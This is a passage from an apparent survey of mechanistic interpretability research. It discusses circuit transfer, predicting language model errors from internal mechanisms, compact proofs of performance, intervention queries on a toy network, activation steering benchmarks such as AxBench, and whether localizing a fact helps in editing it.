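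These models are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the problem worse. Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Some cells in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with plain bars and grids could not have revealed what these cells do.

### Circuits on variants of their own task

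*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a test closer to everyday practice. It uses 32 variants of four tasks that are common in circuit research, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to say what a certain box contains. Its variants differ in whether the question concerns the first object in the list, the second, and so on.

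For each variant, the researchers found a circuit with 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain. Three language models gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
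| What is in the box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, counting each direction separately. Some failures were large. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

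A low score doesn't always mean a wrong output, as {h3} showed in the small network. One-way transfer may also be fairly harmless, since one circuit might contain everything in the other and more. Still, a researcher who has tested a circuit on one variant can't assume that it will predict the model on the next. She can't tell by comparing the circuits' connections either, because pairs that transferred both ways shared about as many as pairs that transferred only one way, with median overlaps of 0.54 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

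Finding the circuit on a more varied dataset raises its score, but perhaps by combining separate mechanisms. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on the boxes task. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task. But 98% of its connections came from one or both of the circuits for the separate tasks, so there is little reason to expect it to cover a third kind of input.

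The researchers propose sorting examples by which connections matter for each, then finding one circuit per group. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, the sorting mostly separated the two variants. In the others, it wasn't consistently better than splitting the data at random. Even with good groups, predicting what the model will do on a new input requires first working out which group the input belongs to, and the researchers leave that problem open.

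### Whether a stable circuit is a good sign

If a model uses different circuits for inputs that call for the same procedure, it may be about to fail on some of them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) develops this idea. It scores each connection by the average change in the model's performance when that connection is ablated, rather than sorting connections into those inside a circuit and those outside it. It then ranks the connections by score for each subtask and measures the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model is stable at level ε if, for every division of the task on an agreed list, the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks is above ε.

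Sun tried this on addition with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using numbers of one to eight digits. A model that had learned that a + b = b + a should treat a long number plus a short one like a short number plus a long one. But the two cases had noticeably different rankings, and their accuracy also differed, sometimes by more than 20%.

A difference between circuits is only sometimes a bad sign. Sun gave another small model, phi-1.5, logical expressions with and without brackets. Adding brackets to a string of "not"s doesn't change the answer, yet the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. Brackets can change the answer when an expression contains "and". For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "not True and False" is false. The model also used different circuits for these expressions, but its accuracy held up much better. To interpret the measure, a researcher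 has to know which differences the task requires.

Another difficulty is that a low correlation between importance scores can come from a change in the inputs, without any change in the procedure. The small network follows the same rule on all four inputs. If we measure each hidden unit's importance by how far the output unit's total falls when we ablate it, the scores for h1 to h4 are 1, 1, 2 and −1 on a = b = 1, and 1, 1, 0 and −1 on a = 1, b = 0. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.33, because h3 contributes nothing when b is 0.

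Sun's evidence consists of correlations on a few tasks. His method also requires the researcher to run the model on each subtask and compare it with the right answers, which would already let her measure its accuracy directly. The method seems more useful for working out why accuracy varies than for predicting low accuracy in advance.

### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

The best evidence that a network's internals can help predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025). In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer wrongly. They used five tasks for which earlier work had identified at least part of the mechanism. In one, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which it can do by comparing the price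 with each bound.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations that should hold an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison.
2. Patch those activations into runs on other questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the patched runs give the output that the algorithm implies for that intermediate result.

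If the result works in other contexts, the model has probably computed it in the usual way, and its answer is more likely to be right. If not, the model may have reached its answer in another way.

The researchers compared this with two simpler approaches. One uses the probability the model gives to its answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations at a convenient place, such as the last word of the prompt. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

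On familiar inputs, the simple methods were competitive. The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by making changes that shouldn't affect the answer but lowered the model's accuracy, such as a new currency symbol, spelling mistakes or another language. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. With the new currency symbol, it scored 0.856, while confidence reached 0.631 at best and the last-word probe 0.627. When the names in the task about who receives something came from another language, it scored 0.997, against 0.767 for confidence. The last-word probe scored 0.822 on the familiar version of that task but only 0.444, worse than guessing, after the researchers rephrased the sentences.

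The method works only as well as researchers understand the mechanism. MMLU questions cover subjects as different as law and algebra and have little in common except their multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, a simple confidence measure predicted correctness slightly better than the method did (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues also found that a causal role isn't enough for prediction, because some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the output but did little to predict whether it would be right. This is probably because the model computes them properly even when it goes wrong later.

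This method adds computation, because the model has to run on the new question first and then again for every patched question. Researchers without an answer key can use it to flag answers that may be wrong. A version that skips the patching and reads the intermediate result with a classifier needs less computation, but it generally did worse.

### Proving how well a network performs

A prediction that holds on every input a researcher tests may still fail on others, but a proof can cover all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten such proofs.

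Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models all work in roughly the same way. In every model, the single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Each proof consists of a calculation and an argument. The calculation takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any model with this architecture, that number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. The simplest calculation is to run the model on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but sequences one number longer would take 64 times as many runs.

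Knowing how the model divides into parts makes the calculation shorter. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with no more than three different numbers in them, so it is enough to check those. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The table gives approximate costs and average results for four of their 102 strategies:

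| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of how the parts combine | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation further weakens the guarantee quickly.

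A proof's guarantee weakens when the researcher doesn't understand parts of the network, because the proof has to assume the worst values those parts could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. In an experiment, she might instead replace those parts with their average activation.

Suppose someone understands h1 and h3 in the small network, but knows only that h2 and h4 are each 0 or 1. The total is a + 2b − 2 + h2 − h4, so for all she knows the last two terms could add anything from −1 to 1. The total could then be as low as 0 when a = b = 1, or as high as 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, and either would make the output wrong. She can be sure of the output only for the other two inputs, so she can guarantee 50% accuracy for a network that is always right. If she discovers that h2 and h4 are always equal, she can guarantee 100%. Learning what h2 does would also be enough, because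 then neither value of h4 could make the output wrong.

The transformers followed the same pattern. Proofs that assumed a particular simple form for the attention weights tended to give higher guarantees for models whose weights were closer to that form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard these proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should lead to a high guarantee from a short calculation.

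The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's matrices separately, each approximation was good. But they didn't know how the errors would combine, so their guarantee had to allow for the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks keep such errors small for no reason that can be stated briefly. If so, worst-case proofs will be hard to extend to deeper networks, and it may be better to settle for estimates of how errors typically combine.

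These guarantees cover every possible sequence, whereas the certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues hold only in regions around listed inputs. But each guarantee is about the share of sequences the network answers correctly, and it applies only to the undamaged network.

Later work has extended the approach to harder tasks, though still in small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of four or five objects into one. The earlier explanation of such networks by Chughtai and colleagues was one of the rival accounts mentioned above. The paper's new explanation gave higher guarantees from shorter proofs than previous ones did, which is a better reason to prefer it than simplicity alone.

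People have so far written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to extending them to larger models. The paper suggests starting from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe several layers with one shared list of features, so a proof would not have to translate between separate lists. In its experiments, however, the crosscoders' reconstructions became less accurate in deeper layers, and a proof would have to allow for the worst possible effect of the reconstruction error.

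## Control: changing what the network does

The goal of control can be to break a behaviour, so that the network stops giving its usual output, or to produce a particular output instead. Suppose a language model completes a sentence with "Mary". Any other output, even a meaningless fragment, would break this behaviour. If the goal is to make the model write "John", only one of the many thousands of words in its vocabulary will do.

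The small network has only two possible outputs, so disrupting its output on a given input always produces the other one. Disrupting an output and producing a chosen one become different aims when several inputs matter. To make the network output 1 on all four inputs, for example, she has to change three outputs and preserve the fourth.

### Breaking a behaviour

Adolfi and colleagues write the ablation query as follows:

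Given: a multi-layer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of units in M.

Return: a set of at most u units whose removal from M changes the output on x, or a report that none exists.

The clamping query adds a value r to the input. Instead of removing the units, the searcher fixes all of them at r.

When a = b = 1, the small network's total is 1 and it outputs 1. The table shows how ablating each hidden unit or clamping it at 2 affects the total.

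| Unit | Total after ablation | Output | Total after clamping at 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| h4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The units that break the output when ablated are h1, h2 and h3, because they raise the total. Clamping a unit at 2 breaks the output only for h4, because h4 lowers the total. {h4} is also the only correct answer to the clamping query with r = 2, since adding any other unit to the set cancels h4's effect. A researcher who tested only ablations would wrongly conclude that she couldn't use h4 to switch the output off.

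However, h1 is indispensable only while h4 is active, because ablating both leaves the output at 1. Adolfi and colleagues therefore describe the units this query returns as necessary "in the current configuration of the network". By contrast, ablating a necessary circuit, such as {h3} or {h1, h2}, breaks the output no matter what else she ablates.

On the other three inputs, no ablation can change the output, but clamping can. When a and b are both 0, clamping h3 at 2 gives a total of 2 and switches the output to 1.

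### Producing a chosen output

The patching query specifies the output by naming an input on which the network already gives it:

Given: a multi-layer perceptron M, a whole number k, an input y, and a set of inputs X.

The task is to find a set C of at most k units such that, for every x in X, patching C with its activations from y makes the network give the output it gives on y, or to report that no such set exists.

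The units outside C keep their activations from x. Let y be a = b = 1, so that the required output is 1.

If X contains only a = 1, b = 0, then h3 is the only hidden unit whose activation differs between the two inputs. Patching h3 gives a total of 1, and patching anything else has no effect. If X contains only a = 0, b = 1, then h3 is already 1, and patching either h1 or h2 is enough. (As before, h4 carries a but pushes the total the wrong way.)

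If X contains both inputs, no single unit is enough, so no such set exists for k = 1. For k = 2, the correct answers are {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}. Both sets also work on a = b = 0. Every unpatched unit is 0 on that input, so patching a set of units is equivalent to running that set alone as a circuit on a = b = 1. The sets that work on a = b = 0 are therefore the four sufficient circuits.

Adolfi and colleagues also define a quasi-minimal version, which has no size limit. A solution is a set of units that works on every input in X, together with one unit, the breaking point, whose removal from the set makes it fail on at least one of those inputs. For the two inputs above, {h1, h2, h3} with h3 as the breaking point is a correct answer, even though either h1 or h2 could be left out. Someone who only wants the new output may not mind the extra unit.

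### What makes control good

Both queries leave out something most people would care about, which is what the intervention does on inputs outside the query. Suppose someone wants the small network to output 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, and to behave as before otherwise. She could clamp any of three units:

| Intervention | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
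| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clamp h1 at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp h4 at −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp h3 at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three interventions have the intended effect, but only the first has no side effects. Clamping h4 changes one output she wanted to keep, and clamping h3 changes two. The size of the intervention doesn't help her choose, because each one changes a single unit.

Good control also has to work on new inputs. Patching h3 works when only b is 0 but fails when only a is 0, so someone who tested only the first case would wrongly expect the patch to work in the second.

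Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, turn similar criteria into measurements for language models. They score how clearly a model's text expresses the intended concept, then look for damage to the model's fluency, abilities and safety. They also test whether the effect transfers to instructions in other languages, and how many training examples a method needs. Their suite doesn't score the size of the intervention, which is a central concern in neuroscience.

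### Control as a test of understanding

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He thought that understanding a system should enable people to repair it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turns this idea into a formal definition of reverse engineering. The definition was meant for brains, but it covers any network whose nodes repeatedly compute values from their inputs.

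An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one moment. The person who claims to have reverse-engineered the network starts with its full wiring, the function at every node, and a list of behaviours that others might request. She must then write a program of at most M bits. Given any request from the list, the program must return a smallest set of interventions that produces the behaviour, or report that this would take more than L interventions. The definition can also allow the program to try up to Q sets of interventions and check whether each one works.

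The limit on the program's length prevents her from storing the answer to every possible request in a long table, which she could do without understanding anything. The requirement that the set be as small as possible is meant to rule out replacing the whole system with one that behaves as desired.

We can try this on the small network, using clamps on hidden units as the interventions. There are sixteen ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to each of the four inputs, and clamping can reach nine of them. The table gives some examples.

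| Requested behaviour | Fewest clamps | One solution |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 only if a and b are both 1 | 0 | Change nothing |
| Output b | 1 | h1 at 1 |
| Output 1 only if a = 0 and b = 1 | 2 | h1 at 1, h2 at 0 |
| Output the opposite of a | 3 | h1 at 1, h2 at 0, h3 at 1 |
| Output the opposite of b | None is enough | No solution |

Getting the opposite of a requires blocking the influence of every unit that raises the total as a rises, while leaving h4 free to lower it. No unit lowers the total as b rises, so no set of clamps can produce the opposite of b. The other six unreachable behaviours are impossible for the same reason. Knowing what h4 responds to and how it affects the total therefore helps here.

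However, Gurushankar and Grover's definition makes the task much too easy because it allows any new function at a node. The hidden layer has a different state for each of the four inputs, so one can replace the output unit's rule with a table that assigns the desired output to each state. All sixteen behaviours then take at most one intervention, and a very short program can specify it without any information about h4's role. Counting interventions therefore doesn't rule out wholesale replacement, and a stricter definition would also have to limit what each intervention can do.

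The definition works better on some of the paper's own examples. In one, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, and a request specifies another node where the message should come out. The program returns a shortest path from the diagonal to that node. It needs memory only for the node's two coordinates and a simple rule for stepping towards the diagonal. The coordinates take 20 bits for a grid of a million nodes.

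Another example uses a network for the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of breaking a signal into frequencies. The task is to change certain outputs, and no others, by altering one node. This is possible only if the number of outputs to be changed is a power of two. The program starts from one of these outputs, steps back through the right number of layers, and uses its single permitted trial to check the node it reaches.

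Gurushankar and Grover also show why a rough description of a system may not be enough to control it. In their example, from the brain's reward network, one group of cells increases a signal to two other regions and a second group decreases it. Suppose the first group's activity is 10 and a doctor wants both regions to receive 5. If each region receives the difference between the two groups' activity, she can set the second group's activity to 5 at its common source. But if one region receives the difference and the other receives the ratio, the second group's activity must reach one region as 5 and the other as 2, which may take two interventions. The description that the first group raises the signal and the second lowers it fits both cases, so it isn't enough to determine which intervention she needs.

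### What the undecidability result covers

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Gurushankar and Grover prove that reverse engineering, as they define it, is undecidable for a broad class of systems.

Their proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, we could give it any system in the class, then ask the resulting program for a behaviour that some systems have and others lack. The program would return an empty set of interventions exactly when the system already had the behaviour, so we could decide, for every system in the class, whether it has that behaviour. But these systems can carry out every computation that a computer with unlimited memory can, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can answer such questions about every possible program.

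The result holds even when the only question is whether anything needs to change, so it has little to do with interventions. It also holds with no limit on the program's length. Gurushankar and Grover obtain similar results for two definitions that don't mention interventions.

The assumptions matter more. The nodes must be able to hold infinitely many values, such as every fraction, and a computation must be able to run for any number of steps. The program may not test interventions on the system, so Q is 0. A single algorithm must also work for every system in the class, so people may still be able to reverse-engineer particular systems, as the grid shows.

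The problem becomes decidable if the nodes can hold only finitely many values, as is the case on actual computers, which store numbers with limited precision. A multi-layer perceptron also stops after a fixed number of layers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds minimal interventions for perceptrons, although such an algorithm could still take far too long to run.

Gurushankar and Grover themselves doubt that minimal interventions matter for artificial networks. Each site in a brain may require surgery, so doctors have a strong reason to intervene in as few places as possible. In software, changing a thousand activations may be no harder than changing one. The three clamps compared above also show that a smaller intervention needn't have fewer side effects, so for software it seems better to measure side effects directly.

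### Steering a language model

Steering is the most common way to control a language model through its activations. While the model runs, a researcher replaces an activation *h* with

*h* + α*w*,

where *w* is a direction in activation space and α is the strength of the intervention. One simple way to find a direction for a concept is to take the average activation on texts that express it and subtract the average on texts that don't. Researchers call this difference-in-means.

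In the small network, subtracting the average hidden activations when a = 0 from those when a = 1 gives a direction for a = 1, which is 1, 1, 0, 1. Adding α times this direction raises the output unit's total by α, because h4 cancels one of the other two contributions. At any strength above 0 and up to 1, the network behaves as though a were always 1, so it outputs b. Above 1, it also outputs 1 when a = 1 and b = 0. Above 2, it outputs 1 on every input. The same direction that makes a precise change at low strength therefore stops the network from using b when the strength is too high.

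*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with existing methods of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the input, so it isn't control in the sense used here. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing training on new examples, which doesn't require knowing what any unit does.

The benchmark uses 500 concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. Wu and colleagues tested versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each concept, they prepared 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. They gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make its responses express the concept. For each steering method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions,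 and scored it on the other half.

Another language model judged each response on three scales from 0 to 2: how well it expressed the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent response that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, which is below their ordinary average of 1.67.

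The table gives scores averaged over the two layers.

| Method | What changes | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained module | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Weights, through a small trained update | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
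| Difference-in-means | Activations, along one calculated direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the larger model, prompting was well ahead of everything else, though even its score was only about half of the maximum. The larger model was much better at following a prompt, while most of the other methods gained little or nothing from its size. (Wu and colleagues had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts.)

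How well activation-based methods did depends partly on which methods we count as activation-based. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it changes activations while the model runs. It matched prompting on the smaller model. Among the methods they classify as steering, only ReFT-r1, which they introduced in the same paper, came close to fine-tuning.

As Wu and colleagues increased the strength of every steering method, responses became less relevant to the instruction. In the later layers, responses also expressed the concept more, so there was a trade-off between relevance and expressing the concept. In the earlier layers, expression of the concept eventually fell as well.

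### How fair the comparison is

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the 9-billion-parameter model and obtained 1.079, so the high score for prompting seems reliable. However, the steering prompts were longer than a one-line request. A language model wrote them, and they averaged 93 tokens (words or parts of words).

The low scores for sparse autoencoders are less reliable. Wu and colleagues took the features' descriptions from an automated pipeline, which often produced narrow descriptions of particular words, and they accept that this explains at least part of the poor steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by using labelled examples to select and label features. Steering with those features worked much better and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting on the 9-billion-parameter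 model.

AxBench's choice of concepts has also drawn criticism. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that features from sparse autoencoders are often very specific, and that AxBench doesn't organise them by subject or level of detail. A method that can make a model mention bridges may be of little use to someone who wants the model to be more cautious. AxBench's instructions are also a general sample, not designed to test particular concepts.

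Scores also depend heavily on the details of the test. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the same 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma model, far above the 0.64 in the original study. The paper used shorter responses and different instructions, and it warns against comparing its figures with the published ones. In the same test, a method called a shift adapter scored 0.867, which is 0.047 below LoRA. That gap is small but statistically clear, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.072.

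AxBench also tests only whether a method can make a concept appear, not whether it can stop a behaviour. Wu and colleagues mention a study by Karvonen and colleagues on stopping models from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when they write code. In that study, no other method improved on sparse autoencoders in one respect without doing worse in another. Sparse autoencoders may be better suited to stopping a narrow behaviour than to producing a chosen one, though one study is thin evidence for that.

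### Steering since AxBench

Newer steering methods have caught up with prompting on the original kind of score. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect on a model. The method learns a direction and a gate that adjusts the strength at each token, instead of adding the same amount everywhere. This fits the small network example, where a fixed strength can be right for one input and too much for another.

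Yang and colleagues tested this method and 22 others on the two Gemma models, using the AxBench concepts and measuring a wider range of side effects. The version of the gated method that acts on every layer beat prompting both at expressing the concept and on the AxBench overall score, but it also did more damage elsewhere. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the scale from 0 to 2. The average loss was 0.12 across eleven measures of side effects, each rescaled to a common range, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the tendency to refuse requests.

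On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Increasing the strength of a given method generally increased both the concept's expression and the side effects. Methods that train the intervention tended to offer a better trade-off than those that calculate a direction from average activations. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training provides feedback on the text the model produces, whereas averaging uses only its activations.

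Some weak interventions improved abilities that nobody had meant to change. When the researchers reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, so weak disturbances in general can't explain the gains. More likely, the model's representation of the concept overlaps with that of something else, so changing one changes the other.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the methods on English and applied them to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the smaller model. The first four columns of figures are in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scales, and the last shows how much of the improvement in overall score remained after transfer.

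| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Gated steering, every layer | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

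With all five methods, the concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English. But the side effects grew, and with difference-in-means the loss of relevance more than doubled. A researcher who checked only whether the concept appeared would have concluded that difference-in-means worked as well in the other languages as in English.

Methods also differ in how much data they need. Difference-in-means keeps a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while the gated method and LoRA need more. A weaker method may therefore still be useful when data is scarce.

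These results come from two fairly small models released in 2024, and the ranking by side effects depends on how one weighs eleven kinds of damage. The concepts also favour prompting, because each one starts as a description in words, which is what a prompt needs. Steering might compare better on behaviour that is hard to put into words, but neither benchmark tests that. Steering does have the practical advantage that researchers can adjust its strength continuously, which they can't do with a prompt. For now, though, increasing the strength is likely to change other things too, and Barez and colleagues say people still lack reliable control.

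## Whether success at one goal brings success at another

Researchers often expect progress on one goal to carry over to the others. Barez and colleagues describe a common hope in the field that understanding how models work inside will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour, but they add that it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough for this. Researchers have now tested several of the premises behind such hopes.

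### Between explanation and prediction

Hempel's view that explanation and prediction share one structure is known as the symmetry thesis. Suppose an astronomer deduces an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon. If the eclipse is still to come, she has predicted it, and if it is over, she has explained it. The deduction is the same either way. The thesis therefore makes two claims:

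- Anyone who had the premises of an adequate explanation in time could have used them to predict the outcome.
- Anyone who has made an adequate prediction can use the same premises afterwards to explain the outcome.

Two well-known examples show that a fact can help people predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. Given the sun's angle, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

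Both examples show that a valid deduction from true laws is not enough for an explanation. Woodward's account also requires that intervening on the explaining factor would change what it explains. Pushing the barometer's needle back up would not stop the storm, and shining a lamp on part of the shadow would not shorten the pole. Hempel was less committed to this half of the thesis and left it open in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965).

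In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the claim that any adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so a doctor can cite syphilis to explain why a patient has paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so the doctor could not have predicted that the patient would. If the doctor's explanation is adequate, an adequate explanation need not make the outcome likely.

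Hempel replied that the explanation is incomplete. It gives a necessary condition for paresis, but not the reason this patient developed it when most others with that condition did not. Similarly, nobody can win a lottery without a ticket, but buying one doesn't explain why a particular person won. If doctors knew the missing facts, they could both complete the explanation and predict the paresis.

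This defence seems right when causes fully determine an outcome, as a trained network's weights and input determine its output scores. A complete explanation of an output would therefore let someone predict it. But explanations of large networks are usually more like the doctor's. In their study of wrong answers, for example, Huang and colleagues found activations that strongly affected the output but hardly helped to predict whether it would be right.

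An explanation of a neural network's output on one input may not apply to the next input. If the explanation cites activations, nobody can use it to predict the output until the network has computed them, so the prediction may come only a few layers before the output.

The circuit {h1, h3} has already shown that the step from prediction to explanation fails for networks too.

### From finding a fact to editing it

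A language model may complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Someone who wants to change what the model says about the Space Needle might reason as follows:

1. A method called causal tracing finds the layers where the model stores the fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.
3. Therefore, an edit will work best at the layers that causal tracing picks out.

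*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this conclusion on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced causal tracing a year earlier. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record its activations and the probability it gives to the right answer.
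2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, here "Space Needle". In one example, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Run the model on the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers. Hase and colleagues restored five perceptron layers at a time.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back:

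tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noisy)).

To edit the facts, the researchers used ROME, another method by Meng and colleagues. It changes the weights of one perceptron layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The rewrite score measures its success. If *p* is the probability of the new answer,

rewrite score = (*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / (1 − *p*(before)).

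ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, because causal tracing had shown large average effects in the early layers. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the rewrite score for edits there, though the correlation should be positive if the reasoning above is right. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

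A weakness of these figures is that there was little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The last layer's poor results probably account for most of the 94.7%.

Other experiments in the study are less open to this objection. The researchers tried four editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was most useful when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. A second model, a second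 dataset and another way of locating facts gave similar results. However, both models are small by current standards, and all the facts were short English statements.

The best place to change a fact is not necessarily where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues suggest that because a transformer builds up information over many layers, an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. Training happened to store the fact in some layers, but it could have used any of many others.

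Another possible objection is that causal tracing doesn't find where a model stores a fact. It restores activations, so it shows where information about the answer is present while the model runs. Hase and colleagues accept that where information is present is a different question from where to intervene, but they still consider the tracing results informative. For example, tracing had drawn attention to the last word of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word than when it targets others.

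A third reply is that a location is only a small part of an explanation. In the small network, we can't tell which of h1, h2 and h4 to clamp just from knowing that they all carry a, but we can if we also know their output weights. The experiments show that a location isn't enough for control, but not that a fuller explanation would be useless. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

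### From a successful edit to a location

Many studies edit part of a model and, if the behaviour changes as expected, treat this as evidence that the part encodes the behaviour. This inference holds only if editing other parts would not have worked as well.

Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that premise on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, an older open model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

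They first repeated a method by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a probe on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each of these heads along its difference-in-means direction. Each new answer's score was its truthfulness rating multiplied by its informativeness rating, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. The selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads.

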